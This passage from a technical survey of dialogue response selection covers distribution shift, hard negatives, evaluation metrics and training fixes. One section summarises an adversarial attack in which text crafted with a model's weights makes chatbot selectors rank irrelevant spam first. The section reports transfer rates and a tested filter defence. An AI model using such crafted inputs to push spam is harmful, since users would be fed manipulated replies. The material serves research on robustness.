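A deployed selector receives candidates and conversations that differ from its training data, and sometimes text that an attacker has written to mislead it.

### Candidates fetched by a search

*Exploring Dense Retrieval for Dialogue Response Selection* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2021) reports that most systems use the selector only to re-rank the short list that a fast search returns. The search often uses BM25, a word-matching formula similar to TF-IDF. It compares the new context with either the stored replies or the conversations in which those replies first appeared. Either way, it discards most off-topic replies, so a selector that has learned only to reject such replies adds little.

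Han and colleagues reproduce this situation in their test with retrieved candidates. Their baseline selector, which scored 86.4% against random negatives, scored 36.2% here, nearly eight points below the 44% expected from picking at random. Every list has ten candidates, so the 44% holds however unevenly the right replies are spread across the lists. The test has 549 contexts, taken from held-out conversations and the log of their chat service. With that many contexts, random picking would rarely score more than about four points above or below 44%. Their best repaired model scored 40.4%, which is also below 44%, but chance could explain that gap.

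Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the baseline's result. Han and colleagues write that "more than two" annotators had to approve a right reply. Taken literally, this means all three, so two people may have approved some of the candidates labelled wrong. But a blind pick is scored against the same labels, and random mistakes in them would push the selector's score towards 44%, not below it. The search itself may help to explain the low score. Suppose the bi-encoder gives each utterance credit for both topic match and coherence, and fetches those with the highest totals. An utterance with a weak topic match gets onto the list only if it is very coherent, while one with a strong match can be less coherent. Within the list, the closest topic matches then tend to be the less coherent replies, and a selector that relies on topic picks them. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. Han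 and colleagues did not test for it, but they could do so by checking whether the candidates closest to the context in topic were less often sensible than the others.

Ten-candidate benchmarks also guarantee that the right reply is on the list, whereas a real search may miss it. Penha and Hauff (2023), in *Do the Findings of Document and Passage Retrieval Generalize to the Retrieval*, searched whole collections for the one reply that actually came next. They used three sets of conversations in which people seek help: MANtIS, from 14 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites; MSDialog, from a Microsoft support forum; and a newer set of Ubuntu chats. The table gives the share of contexts for which the search placed the recorded reply in its top ten:

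| Search method | MANtIS | MSDialog | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 29.9% | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| ANCE, a bi-encoder trained on web searches | 11.1% | 12.4% | 2.8% |
| Bi-encoder trained on 1.17 billion varied examples | 34.1% | 33.9% | 9.7% |
| The same, trained further on each dataset | 30.7% | 38.7% | 12.8% |

Even the best method in each column missed the recorded reply for 61% to 87% of contexts, and a selector cannot choose a reply that the search did not find.

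Some of these misses are harmless, because another reply on the list may do just as well. In one Ubuntu chat, someone asks when the Dapper version will come out, is told "14 days", and objects that it was supposed to be tonight. The recorded reply is "just kidding couple hours". The search found a message saying that Dapper might be delayed, which counts as wrong although it would be a reasonable reply. Penha and Hauff do not report how often this happens.

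### Training on one source and testing on another

The table also shows how well the search models performed on unfamiliar conversations. The bi-encoder trained only on web searches did worse than BM25 on all three datasets, while the one trained on varied data, including dialogues, did better on all three. The second model's success on MANtIS is weaker evidence of transfer, because its training data included Stack Exchange. Penha and Hauff suspect that this is also why further training on MANtIS lowered its score.

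An earlier paper by the same researchers tested selectors instead of searches. Penha and Hauff (2021), in *On the Calibration and Uncertainty of Neural Learning to Rank Models*, trained a BERT cross-encoder on each of the three datasets, with on-topic negatives that BM25 had retrieved. They then changed either the conversations or the method of choosing wrong replies. In the last column of the table, the wrong replies are those whose vectors were closest to the context's. The scores are R10@1:

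| Trained on | Tested on MANtIS | Tested on MSDialog | Tested on Ubuntu | Random negatives | Negatives close in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANtIS | 61.5% | 65.3% | 42.2% | 26.3% | 31.0% |
| MSDialog | 39.8% | 65.2% | 49.5% | 29.8% | 23.9% |
| Ubuntu | 34.9% | 30.6% | 83.4% | 31.8% | 18.2% |

The selectors averaged 70% under their training conditions and 44% on another dataset with the same kind of negatives. Changing the negatives lowered the average further, to 29% with random ones and 24% with ones close in meaning.

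The result for random negatives is surprising because they are usually the easy ones. Mislabelled negatives cannot explain it, as a random turn is seldom an acceptable reply. The selectors may have learned the opposite shortcut. BM25 chooses wrong replies that share words with the context, so very high overlap was probably a sign of a wrong reply in training. A selector that learned to penalise overlap would then favour random negatives, which share few words with the context. Penha and Hauff did not test this explanation, but a rough comparison supports it. With random negatives, TF-IDF ranked the right reply first in 41.0% of lists on the older Ubuntu corpus, while the BERT selector trained on Ubuntu did so in only 31.8% on the newer one. Training on on-topic negatives alone may therefore replace a preference for overlap with a bias against it.

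Selectors did not always score lower on new conversations. The selector trained on MANtIS did as well on MSDialog as the one trained on MSDialog, but in the other direction the score fell from 61.5% to 39.8%. MANtIS is about five times larger and covers more subjects, and either could explain the difference.

Shared subject matter was not enough for good transfer. MANtIS includes the site Ask Ubuntu, but the selector trained on it scored 42.2% on Ubuntu chats, while the one trained on MSDialog, which comes from Microsoft's forum, scored 49.5%. The form of the conversations may matter more. Replies average 43 words in MANtIS and 71 in MSDialog, but 11 in the Ubuntu chats. A lower score on a new dataset can therefore reflect shorter messages or a different style, and does not by itself show that a selector relied on topic.

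Penha and Hauff also tested whether a system could detect that none of its candidates was right. They removed the right reply from half of the lists and trained a separate classifier to tell these lists from the rest. With random negatives and only the selector's scores as input, the classifier achieved a macro F1 of 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing would give about 0.5. They then ran the selector several times with random parts of the network switched off and gave the classifier the variation in each score as well. This raised its F1 to between 0.70 and 0.94, so the variation helped detect missing replies even where the selector ranked badly. However, the classifier learned from labelled lists of the same kind as those in its test, and a chatbot facing a new kind of candidate would not have such lists.

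### Changes of topic within a conversation

In a long conversation, a reply can match the context closely but suit a topic the speakers have left, like the coupon reply in the conversation about nuts and clips. *Topic-Aware Multi-turn Dialogue Modeling* (2020) presents TADAM, a selector that cuts the context into segments by topic, without labelled examples, and then matches the candidate with each segment. On the E-commerce corpus, where changes of topic are obvious, it beat the best earlier method by 3.3%. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-turn Dialogue Comprehension from a Topic-aware Perspective*, use the same segments both to choose replies and to answer questions about conversations.

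Chat rooms pose a related problem because several conversations overlap. *Response Selection for Multi-Party Conversations with Dynamic Topic Tracking* (2020) describes Topic-BERT, which filters the context and learns to recognize which messages share a topic. On a set of Ubuntu chats, plain BERT ranked the right reply first 28.7% of the time and Topic-BERT 69.6%. Training it jointly to predict topics and to separate the conversations raised this to 72.6%. Topic-BERT also had extra training on text from the task, so topic may not account for the whole gain.

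In a crowded chat room, topic is a useful cue because a message on another subject probably belongs to someone else's conversation. A selector that ignored topic to avoid the shortcut would lose this information. But a selector must also choose the right reply within the conversation, and these gains do not show that either model can reject a wrong reply on the current topic.

### Good replies that share no words

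Gupta and colleagues report that all their baseline models tended to give low scores to indirect replies, such as answering "Will you join us for the concert?" with "It is supposed to rain this week." The answer shares no words with the question and seems to change the subject, but most people would hear a reason for not going. The baselines were trained on different kinds of wrong replies, so the problem was not confined to models trained on random negatives. Gupta and colleagues give only this example and no failure rate, so how often the models fail this way is unknown.

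The invented corpus with 100 topics shows how hard it is for such a reply to be selected. A reply on any one other topic has odds of about 1 to 10 of being the true next turn, while an incoherent but on-topic reply, such as "The concert was wonderful", has odds of 30 to 1. To match those odds, the remark about rain would have to be about 300 times as common after this invitation as among weather replies in general. It would be selected more easily against random negatives, because nearly all of them would be off topic too.

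A low score could also come from a lack of knowledge. Gupta and colleagues say these cases require social and common-sense understanding, such as knowing that many concerts take place outdoors and that people often decline invitations by giving a reason. A minimal edit could help distinguish a lack of knowledge from reliance on word overlap. If changing "It is supposed to rain this week" to "It is supposed to rain at the concert" raised the score sharply, the selector would probably be responding to the shared word, since both versions require the same inference. A small rise would mean little, however, because the second version is slightly more explicit.

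### Text written to fool a selector

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) studied an attacker who wants a chatbot to choose an irrelevant message, which could carry spam or advertising. The attacker has a complete copy of the selector, including its weights, and can add text to the candidates. The researchers used this access to find text that the selector would score highly even though it was unrelated to the conversation.

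Researchers attacked the published bi-encoder and poly-encoder on 1,000 PersonaChat contexts, each with 20 candidates. Nonsense text, made with no attempt at fluency, ranked first more than 99% of the time against both models. More natural-looking text ranked first about 86% of the time. The bi-encoder gave the nonsense an average score of 23.8, compared with 17.1 for the true reply.

The attack works without repeating the context's keywords. Song and colleagues banned the context's content words from the attack text, along with at least 500 other words that the model scored as most similar to the context. They also measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares texts using word vectors that reflect the surrounding words. True replies scored 0.14, while the nonsense attack text averaged −0.31 and the natural-looking attack text −0.10.

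The ban on similar words did not remove every connection with the subject, so looser associations between words may still play a part. In one published example, the speaker says they went to school to be a vet, and the attack text mentions an animal and a soldier. The selector may have responded to both senses of "vet", an animal doctor and a veteran.

The attack probably also works because training on real conversations determines how a selector should score sentences that people write, but not strings that nobody would write. For such strings, the ratio p(r|c)/p(r) has no useful value to learn, and the network's output can be almost anything. An attacker with the model's weights can search for the strings with the highest output. Similar attacks also worked on models for detecting paraphrases, ranking documents and summarizing news, so the problem is not limited to response selection. A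 selector that no longer favored shared words could still be vulnerable to this attack.

Complete access to the target model is a demanding requirement, but access to a closely related model might be enough. Between 68% and 77% of the text made against either the bi-encoder or the poly-encoder also ranked first on the other, and both models started from the same pretrained network. In paraphrase detection, text made against BERT never fooled RoBERTa, which had different pretraining. The attacker also has to prepare text for a particular context, and Song and colleagues did not test whether that text would rank first in other conversations. A BM25 search might keep the text off the candidate list because it shares no content words with the context. A bi-encoder search would offer less protection, since the attack also fooled the bi-encoder.

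Song and colleagues also tested a filter that removes text which a language model finds improbable. Catching 90% of the nonsense attacks removed only 5.2% of genuine PersonaChat text, but catching 90% of the natural-looking attacks removed 93.8% of it. They also suggest training a detector of machine-written text and using attack text in training, but they tested neither. Gupta and colleagues doubt that such text makes good training material, since unrelated replies are easy to classify. However, the attacked selectors had misclassified this text, so whether training on it helps still needs to be tested.

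### Automatic scoring of chatbots

The same weaknesses can affect a model that grades replies instead of choosing them. Gupta and colleagues trained a BERT scorer on random negatives and compared its scores with 1,500 human ratings of replies. The rank correlation was 0.313, which was better than BLEU's 0.004 but still left most of the variation in human judgement unexplained.

Khalid and Lee (2022), in *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, altered good replies to test dialogue evaluation metrics for particular faults. One of the metrics, DialogRPT, was trained on Reddit votes and reply counts, and has a component trained to tell human replies from random ones. In one of their examples, two people plan to go out singing and one asks "When shall we go?" DialogRPT scored the real answer, "What about six?", at 0.05 and "OK. Let's make it." at 0.43. The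 real answer shares no words with the conversation, while three of the four words in the other reply appear in it.

Khalid and Lee also tested Pang-C, which measures coherence with a version of GPT-2 further trained on DailyDialog. They counted an error whenever a metric failed to score an altered reply clearly below the original. The table averages the error rates over DailyDialog, Reddit and PersonaChat, with 100 altered conversations of each type from each source:

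| Change to the reply | DialogRPT errors | Pang-C errors |
|---|---|---|
| The other speaker's last answer added in front | 93% | 2% |
| Words or phrases repeated within it | 89% | 3% |
| Altered to contradict the conversation | 79% | 41% |
| Replaced with a dull reply or an earlier turn | 49% | 85% |
| Replaced with a random turn or a later one | 28% | 48% |

DialogRPT was best at rejecting replacement replies, the task most similar to its training, which used random replies. Its error rate on this task was only 13% on Reddit, the source of its training data. It was worst when the altered reply repeated what the other speaker had just said. Khalid and Lee take this as evidence that it gives higher scores to replies similar to the context. About three-quarters of these altered replies scored higher than the originals, so DialogRPT did more than fail to penalize the repetition. When words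 were repeated within the reply, the two versions mostly got similar scores, which suggests that this kind of repetition has little effect on the score more than it suggests that it raises it.

The added answer also makes the reply longer, so part of the effect could come from length. Adding an equally long sentence from another conversation would test this. Khalid and Lee estimate that their automatic alterations worked as intended 84% of the time. The failed alterations make small differences unreliable but cannot explain a gap between 93% and 2%.

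The contrast with Pang-C fits the idea that random negatives encourage a preference for repetition, but the metrics differ in too many other ways to establish the cause. Pang-C has its own faults. It probably accepts dull replies because a language model estimates p(r|c), the probability of a reply given the context, which is high for common phrases such as "I don't know". A classifier trained on random negatives learns p(r|c)/p(r), and dividing by p(r), the reply's overall probability, removes the advantage of being common.

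A third metric in the study, which predicts user satisfaction, had error rates near 100% on most of the alterations because it gave nearly every conversation the same score. People had given most of its training conversations similar ratings. Its errors therefore do not show a bias toward any kind of reply.

Developers also use automatic metrics to train chatbots, and Khalid and Lee warn that the chatbots can acquire the metrics' biases. A chatbot trained to get high scores from DialogRPT could often raise its score by repeating the user's last answer before giving its own reply.

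## Training on harder wrong replies

The most direct fix is to include on-topic wrong replies in the training data, so that a selector can no longer eliminate most of its loss by matching topics.

### Why training needs both kinds

The ideal score compares how often a reply follows a context with how often it appears as a wrong reply for that context. If the wrong replies are random turns on the same topic as the context, on-topic replies are about as common among the wrong replies as among the right ones. The topic term then nearly cancels, so the score depends mostly on the coherence term.

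Off-topic replies are another matter. In the invented corpus with 100 topics, one true reply in ten changes the subject. If every negative is on topic, the only off-topic replies in the training data are right ones, so the ideal classifier accepts any off-topic reply. The table shows the probability it would give to three kinds of reply after training on equal numbers of right and wrong ones:

| Negatives in training | Coherent, on topic | Incoherent, on topic | Off topic |
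|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.996 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| All on topic | 0.73 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Half of each | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

Only the mixture puts the coherent reply above 0.5 and the other two below it.

Sai and colleagues ran this comparison on real models. They retrained their reply scorers on DailyDialog++ with random negatives, on-topic negatives or both. Guessing would be 50% accurate:

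| Model | Negatives in training | Accuracy, random negatives | Accuracy, on-topic negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.35% | 68.94% |
| RUBER-Large | On-topic | 63.99% | 90.49% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.91% | 86.54% |
| BERT+DNN | Random | 74.67% | 60.14% |
| BERT+DNN | On-topic | 60.49% | 87.67% |
| BERT+DNN | Both | 73.87% | 86.61% |
| DEB | Random | 88.29% | 66.75% |
| DEB | On-topic | 86.24% | 82.04% |
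| DEB | Both | 88.67% | 92.65% |

When trained with only on-topic negatives, RUBER-Large and BERT+DNN became good at rejecting those but lost much of their ability to reject random ones. Training on both kinds restored most of it. DEB seems to be an exception because it had already learned to reject random negatives during its pretraining on Reddit. Adding random negatives to DEB's training raised its accuracy against on-topic ones by more than ten points, which does not follow from the argument about the ideal score.

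*Keyword-Attentive Deep Semantic Matching* (2020) reports a related result for judging whether two texts match. With random wrong pairs, training converged before the model had seen half the pairs. With wrong pairs chosen for shared keywords or made by replacing entities, convergence took two to three passes through the data. Accuracy on wrong pairs rose from 56.5% to 91.6%, while accuracy on right pairs fell from 98.5% to 96.2%.

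### Length and style as new shortcuts

Adding just 500 on-topic negatives to DEB's training data, five for each of 100 contexts, raised the share of such replies it rejected from 45.6% to 70.85%. These examples may have led DEB to use what it had already learned about conversation, much as a small number of extra examples corrected BERT in McCoy and colleagues' inference tests. But DEB may also have learned to recognize how annotators write wrong replies, which average nearly four words longer than the right ones and are often oddly phrased.

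A style shortcut would also explain why RUBER-Large scored only 63.99% against random negatives. Random negatives are replies from other conversations and probably read much like right replies. A model that recognized only the annotators' way of writing wrong replies would accept nearly all of them. RUBER-Large may therefore have scored low because it did not learn that off-topic replies are wrong or because it relied on style.

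Sai and colleagues' BERT regressor compares each candidate with a known right reply, without using the conversation itself. Training it with on-topic wrong replies raised its accuracy on such replies from 67.57% to 75.92%. Some of this gain may come from the candidates' style, although the known reply also reveals a good deal about the conversation. Training a model on the candidates alone, or just on their length, would measure the effect of style more directly.

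### Ways of making negatives

Writing on-topic negatives by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers looked for automatic methods. These methods also help with the question of style, because researchers can train a selector on negatives from one source and test it on negatives from another.

The simplest source of harder wrong replies is a keyword search. Gupta and colleagues used BM25 to find the replies closest to each context and removed the right reply if it turned up. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an employer tells an applicant that they have failed a job interview, the applicant asks why, and the employer suggests that the applicant may not be resourceful enough. The wrong replies that BM25 found included "I am sorry, sir. Can you tell me your room number?" and a word-for-word copy of the applicant's own question. A search can therefore also provide examples of wrongly repeated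 turns, but it can only return replies that are already in the collection.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling Matters!*, used the selector itself to pick negatives as it trained. Their semi-hard sampling draws ten random replies for a context, scores them with the current selector g, and uses the reply r that minimizes

|g(c, r⁺) − g(c, r) − α|,

where r⁺ is the right reply and α is a margin. They tried eight margins and chose 0.07. If the right reply scores 0.90, for example, the target is 0.83. Given random replies that score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, the method takes the one at 0.80. The reply at 0.95 might be acceptable, and the selector has little to learn from the one at 0.40.

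Semi-hard sampling helped only slightly. On Ubuntu, it raised SMN's R10@1 from 72.6% with the usual fixed negatives to 76.2%, but drawing a new random negative each time already gave 75.3%. It also finds few on-topic negatives, because it starts from random replies. In the invented corpus, only about one in ten sets of ten random replies would contain a reply on the context's topic.

Gupta and colleagues used GPT-2 to generate new wrong replies. Their mask-and-fill method takes a correct reply, an earlier turn or a reply found by search, and blanks out at least two stretches of it. GPT-2, trained to fill such blanks, then fills them with an unrelated conversation as context. In their example, a hotel asks a guest "Did you enjoy your stay at our hotel?" The original reply says that the guest enjoyed the stay. The altered one keeps some of the original words but refers to "the marriage" and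 no longer makes sense.

The method has several safeguards against accidentally producing an acceptable reply. The model cannot put the original words back, and it is 100 times less likely than usual to choose any of the ten words most closely related to them. Gupta and colleagues also discard any result that differs from the original by fewer than two content words. A language model then picks the most fluent of up to four versions.

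In their keyword-guided method, they train GPT-2 to write a whole reply from a conversation and a few keywords, then give it keywords from the real context together with an unrelated conversation. For the context "How long did it take you to get your license?", the keyword was "license" and the unrelated conversation was about visiting a park. The model wrote "We will bring our license and documents." A variant called Key-sem replaces about half of the keywords with related words, such as "easter" for "christmas", so that some negatives match the context in meaning without repeating its words.

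PNEG, the method of Lee and colleagues, prompts GPT-3, a much larger language model, with two conversations from DailyDialog++ and their hand-written wrong replies. The prompt then gives a new conversation and asks for five irrelevant responses containing the new conversation's keywords. In one case, a speaker tells Paul about an invitation to an interview, Paul says the speaker needs to prepare, and the speaker asks how. GPT-3's wrong replies included "Did you remember to register for the interview?" and "To be honest man, I don't know what to say," though the second could pass as a reasonable answer.

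Five GPT-3 replies cost about $0.03, roughly a tenth of what human writers would cost. The replies depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When Lee and colleagues asked for "negative" responses instead of "irrelevant" ones, GPT-3 wrote emotionally negative replies. Cutting the pool of example conversations from 9,259 to nine lowered the trained selector's score on on-topic negatives only from 94.1% to 93.8%.

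Later work uses the same approach with newer models. *SLIDE* (2024) had GPT-4 write five right and five on-topic wrong replies for each of 2,000 contexts in both PersonaChat and TopicalChat. People checked a sample of 1,200 replies. *DRE* added a step in which GPT-4 revises its own output.

### Which negatives worked best

Gupta and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both trained BERT selectors on these negatives and tested them on DailyDialog++. Gupta and colleagues measured accuracy on individual replies, where guessing scores 50%. Lee and colleagues measured how often the selector ranked the right reply above five wrong ones, where guessing scores 17%. Apart from the random baseline, each training set combined random negatives with those from the method named:

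| Negatives in training | Gupta and colleagues: on-topic test | Gupta and colleagues: random test | Lee and colleagues: on-topic test | Lee and colleagues: random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random only | 77.82% | 89.34% | 67.4% | 86.5% |
| Semi-hard | 79.05% | 89.32% | 67.2% | 88.1% |
| BM25 | 84.42% | 87.68% | 85.7% | 84.5% |
| Key-sem | 87.02% | 89.31% | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| Mask-and-fill | 87.45% | 88.32% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
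| PNEG | – | – | 93.7% | 86.7% |
| Written by people | 91.22% | 88.04% | 95.4% | 87.0% |

Training with on-topic negatives greatly improved results on the on-topic test and usually made them slightly worse on the random one. In the accuracy test, mask-and-fill negatives raised accuracy by 9.6 points against on-topic negatives and lowered it by 1.0 against random ones. Negatives written by people raised it by 13.4 points and lowered it by 1.3. Semi-hard sampling hardly improved results on the on-topic test, as expected, since it rarely finds on-topic replies.

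The BM25 negatives are ordinary replies from other conversations, not replies that annotators wrote to be wrong. They still produced about half of the gain from human-written negatives in the accuracy test and about two-thirds in the ranking test, so the annotators' style cannot account for all of the improvement.

The two comparisons between generating wrong replies with GPT-2 and searching for them had different results. In the paper that introduced mask-and-fill, this generation method beat BM25 search by three points. Lee and colleagues found that the two methods worked about equally well when training BERT, but that BM25 was better when training ELECTRA, at 90.0% against 87.7%.

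PNEG came close to human writers, but its prompts contain human-written replies from the same dataset as the test. The length of its replies correlated with the length of the examples in the prompt (0.34), so some of its lead may come from shared style. Lee and colleagues also tested it on PersonaChat, where the hard candidate is a copied turn and matching the annotators' style doesn't help. The right reply came first in 68.4% of lists after training on PNEG's replies, compared with 63.7% for BM25, 33.8% for semi-hard sampling and 31.6% for random negatives. PNEG's lead over BM25 shrank from 8.0 points to 4.7.

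The drop was larger on PersonaChat, where the selector's score against random negatives fell from 81.5% to 77.4% with PNEG and to 71.8% with BM25. One possible reason is the bias against overlap that seems to arise when most of the hard negatives come from a keyword search.

These tests all use wrong replies that researchers chose or commissioned. The 1,500 human ratings that Gupta and colleagues used are a better guide to real dialogue systems, because such systems wrote or selected nearly all of the rated replies. The Pearson correlation between scores and ratings was 0.296 after training on random negatives, 0.310 with BM25, 0.338 with mask-and-fill, 0.348 with human-written negatives and 0.382 with Key-sem. The best result is a clear improvement, but the scores still explain only about 15% of the variation in the ratings, up from 9%.

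Training on human-written negatives worked best on the on-topic test, where the wrong replies are also human-written, but not for predicting human ratings. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to imitate the errors that dialogue systems make, such as replying as the wrong speaker. They also tried simple rules that swap pronouns, names and numbers or add a "not". These rules did not improve accuracy on the on-topic test, which was 77.23%, but they raised the correlation with human ratings to 0.324, above BM25. A method's score on DailyDialog++ therefore does not reliably predict how useful it will be in a working system.

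*Emphasising Structured Information* (2024) found that DEB and scorers trained with mask-and-fill agreed with human judgements of on-topic wrong replies more closely than USR did, a scorer trained on random negatives. The scorers also differ in design and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the negatives.

### Mislabelled negatives

The more closely a reply labeled wrong resembles a good one, the more likely it is to be acceptable. A perfect search for such replies would return only acceptable ones. A selector trained on these as negatives would learn nothing, because they would be indistinguishable from the right replies.

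Even a smaller share of mislabelled negatives weakens the training signal. In the invented corpus, when all the negatives are random turns on the context's topic, the ideal classifier gives a reply with the sign of coherence nine times the odds it gives a reply without it. If a third of these negatives were instead as coherent as true replies, the ratio would fall to about four. The ideal classifier would still rank replies with the sign higher, but a real selector would find the difference harder to learn.

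Penha and Hauff (2022), in *Sparse and Dense Approaches for the Full-rank Retrieval of Responses for Dialogues*, found the problem in an earlier account of their search experiments, when they trained the bi-encoder with negatives from different sources. They also read 90 negatives from each source and counted the acceptable ones. The last three columns show how often the recorded reply was in the top ten:

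| Negatives in training | Acceptable, out of 90 | MANtIS | MSDialog | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 30.7% | 38.7% | 12.8% |
| Top ten from BM25 | 6 | 27.1% | 31.6% | 8.7% |
| Top ten from a bi-encoder | 30 | 14.6% | 30.6% | 5.1% |
| Ranks 91 to 100 from a bi-encoder | not counted | 31.6% | 39.7% | 10.7% |

As the search improved, more acceptable replies were labelled as wrong and the trained model got worse. Taking replies from lower in the search results, which are less likely to be acceptable, recovered most of the lost performance and did slightly better than random negatives on two of the three datasets.

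Mislabelling probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Penha and Hauff found no acceptable replies among the BM25 negatives they read from MANtIS, but training on BM25 negatives still lowered the score on that dataset by 3.6 points. The counts come from only nine conversations, so they are rough. Searching a whole collection also differs from choosing among similar candidates, because most replies in the collection are off topic and the search mainly has to reject those. This may be why BM25 negatives hurt here but helped BERT on DailyDialog++.

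Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they always used the highest-scoring of the ten random replies as the negative. SMN's R10@1 on Ubuntu fell to 66.7%, compared with 75.3% when the negative was chosen at random. They attribute the drop to acceptable replies being used as negatives, which is plausible even though the ten replies were random. If 5% of random negatives are acceptable, as in Sai and colleagues' check, 40% of sets of ten would contain at least one, and choosing the highest-scoring reply would tend to select it.

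Methods that write replies to be wrong seem to have less trouble. Lee and colleagues had people sort 500 negatives from each of three sources:

| Source | Easy to reject | Hard to reject | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-and-fill | 56.6% | 41.0% | 2.4% |
| PNEG | 43.6% | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Written by people | 47.4% | 51.2% | 1.4% |

PNEG produced the most hard negatives but also the most mislabelled ones. Nearly half of the human-written replies counted as easy, partly because Lee and colleagues labelled a reply easy whenever the three judges were split.

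### Negatives checked by people

A more expensive solution is to collect the replies that a working chatbot considers and have people label them. Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022) did this at Amazon in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, using spoken conversations between users and an experimental chatbot. Several programs proposed replies to each user turn, some from templates and most from versions of GPT-2. Annotators marked a reply as appropriate if it was relevant and did not contradict what the chatbot had said before. The training set has 1,501 conversations, with 17,778 appropriate replies and 78,273 inappropriate ones.

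They trained the same BERT selector on this set and on versions of it with artificial negatives. The test used labelled replies from 142 other conversations, with about five candidates per turn. The table shows how often each selector ranked an appropriate reply first:

| Right replies in training | Wrong replies in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All that annotators accepted | Checked by people | 65.9% |
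| One per turn | Checked by people | 62.8% |
| One per turn | Similar in meaning to the right reply | 53.3% |
| One per turn | Mask-and-fill | 53.2% |
| One per turn | Random, half from the same conversation | 50.6% |
| One per turn | Random, from other conversations | 48.8% |

Choosing a reply at random would score roughly 32% to 39%, depending on whether the published counts include turns with no appropriate reply, which the researchers left out of the test. Artificial on-topic negatives improved on random ones by about 4.5 points, and human-checked negatives added about 9.5 more. Hedayatnia and colleagues put the advantage of checked negatives over mask-and-fill at 13 points, but the better selector in that comparison also had several right replies per turn. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because the score of 62.8% varied by about five points between runs.

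In one example, the chatbot asks what kind of pet the user has, and the user says it's a dog. The selector trained on negatives similar to the right reply chose "cool! what kind of pet?", which repeats the question. The selector trained on checked negatives chose a reply that asks about the breed.

The number of negatives does not explain the advantage, because the mask-and-fill version had 76,307, almost as many as the checked set. As the researchers added more artificial negatives, scores rose at first and then fell. They attribute the drop to mislabelled replies.

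However, the advantage may come more from the source of the replies than from the checking. The checked negatives came from the same programs as the test candidates, so the selector trained on the kind of error it would meet in the test. It could also have learned to recognize, by style, the programs whose replies tend to be good, which would be a new shortcut. Testing it on replies from programs not in its training data would show how much it relied on this shortcut. Hedayatnia and colleagues could not release their data because of users' privacy, so other researchers cannot run that test on the same conversations.

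## Changing what the model is trained to do

On-topic negatives take a lot of work to write by hand, and those found by search are sometimes acceptable replies. Other methods keep the random negatives but change what the selector learns from them. Some add training tasks that depend on the order of the turns, and others change the loss so that the selector benefits less from relying on shared words.

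### Putting turns back in order

Whang and colleagues, who devised the copied-turn test, trained selectors on three extra tasks alongside response selection. Each task starts from a run of consecutive turns in a training conversation, so it needs no human labels. They used runs of five turns, but this example has four. In turn 1, a traveller writes "My train leaves at nine". In turn 2, a friend asks "Do you need a lift to the station?" In turn 3, the traveller answers "Yes please, that would help", and in turn 4, the friend writes "I'll pick you up at half past eight".

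| Task | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Turns 1, 2 and 4 in order, followed by turn 3 on its own | The gap between turns 2 and 4 |
| Deletion | All four turns in order, with "Have you tried restarting the printer?" added after turn 2 | The question about the printer |
| Search | Turns 1 to 3 in jumbled order, followed by turn 4 | Turn 3, which came just before turn 4 |

The input has a marker at every possible answer, and the network gives each marker a probability of being the target. Training minimizes the equally weighted sum of the three task losses and the selection loss.

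In insertion and search, every turn comes from the same conversation, so topic helps little and the model has to learn which turn follows which. Deletion is closer to next-sentence prediction, because the added turn is usually off topic.

The table shows R10@1 on the copied-turn test. The last column estimates the score a model would get if it picked the right reply and the copied turn equally often.

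| Selector | Without the tasks | With the tasks | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 19.9% | 31.0% | 42% |
| BERT+ | 20.3% | 36.3% | 44% |
| ELECTRA | 30.4% | 39.7% | 43% |
| ELECTRA+ | 32.9% | 43.7% | 44% |
| Average | 25.9% | 37.7% | 43% |

The tasks raised the average by about 12 points on the altered lists, compared with two points on the original lists. But only ELECTRA+ reached an even choice, and the other three selectors still chose the copied turn more often than not. With the tasks, scores on the altered lists also tended to improve during training instead of getting worse.

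Whang and colleagues also tried each combination of tasks on a plain ELECTRA selector, which scored 82.6% on the original Ubuntu lists with no extra task. Adding search alone raised this to 83.4%, insertion alone to 83.6%, deletion alone to 84.8%, and all three together to 85.4%. Whang and colleagues suggest that deletion is the best of the three for learning consistency and coherence. A simpler explanation is that the wrong candidates in this test are random, so a model can score well by matching topics, which deletion trains it to do. Insertion and search might matter more on the copied-turn test, but the researchers did not run the comparison on that test.

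Results on the E-commerce corpus, whose wrong candidates come from a keyword search, give some further support. The tasks raised scores there by 3.3 to 3.9 points, depending on the selector, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 points on Ubuntu. But E-commerce scores started lower, so they also had more room to rise.

### Negatives from the same conversation

Han, Hong and colleagues (not the Han of the Korean tests) changed post-training in *Fine-grained Post-training for Improving Retrieval-based Dialogue Systems* (2021). Post-training is extra pretraining on a benchmark's own text before selection training, which BERT+ also had. They treated each turn as a reply to the three turns before it, or the two before it on Douban. This produced 12 million short pairs from half a million Ubuntu conversations.

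BERT then learned to fill in hidden words and to sort replies into three classes: a random turn, another turn from the same conversation, and the true next turn. Topic can identify the random turn but seldom separates the other two. This stage therefore adds on-topic negatives to the training without extra labelling, although some of them would probably be acceptable replies.

The finished selector scored 91.1% on Ubuntu and 87.0% on E-commerce, where BERT without post-training scored 80.8% and 61.0%. The next table breaks down the gain on Ubuntu:

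| Post-training | R10@1 on Ubuntu |
|---|---|
| None | 80.8% |
| Hidden words | 85.1% |
| Hidden words and next-sentence prediction | 86.4% |
| The same two tasks, with short contexts | 90.4% |
| Hidden words and three classes, with short contexts | 91.1% |

Short contexts added 4.0 points, and the third class added only 0.7. Replacing the three classes with sentence-order prediction lowered the score to 86.5%, even though only that task requires coherence. Random candidates again explain the pattern, since a selector can reject most of them without using information about order.

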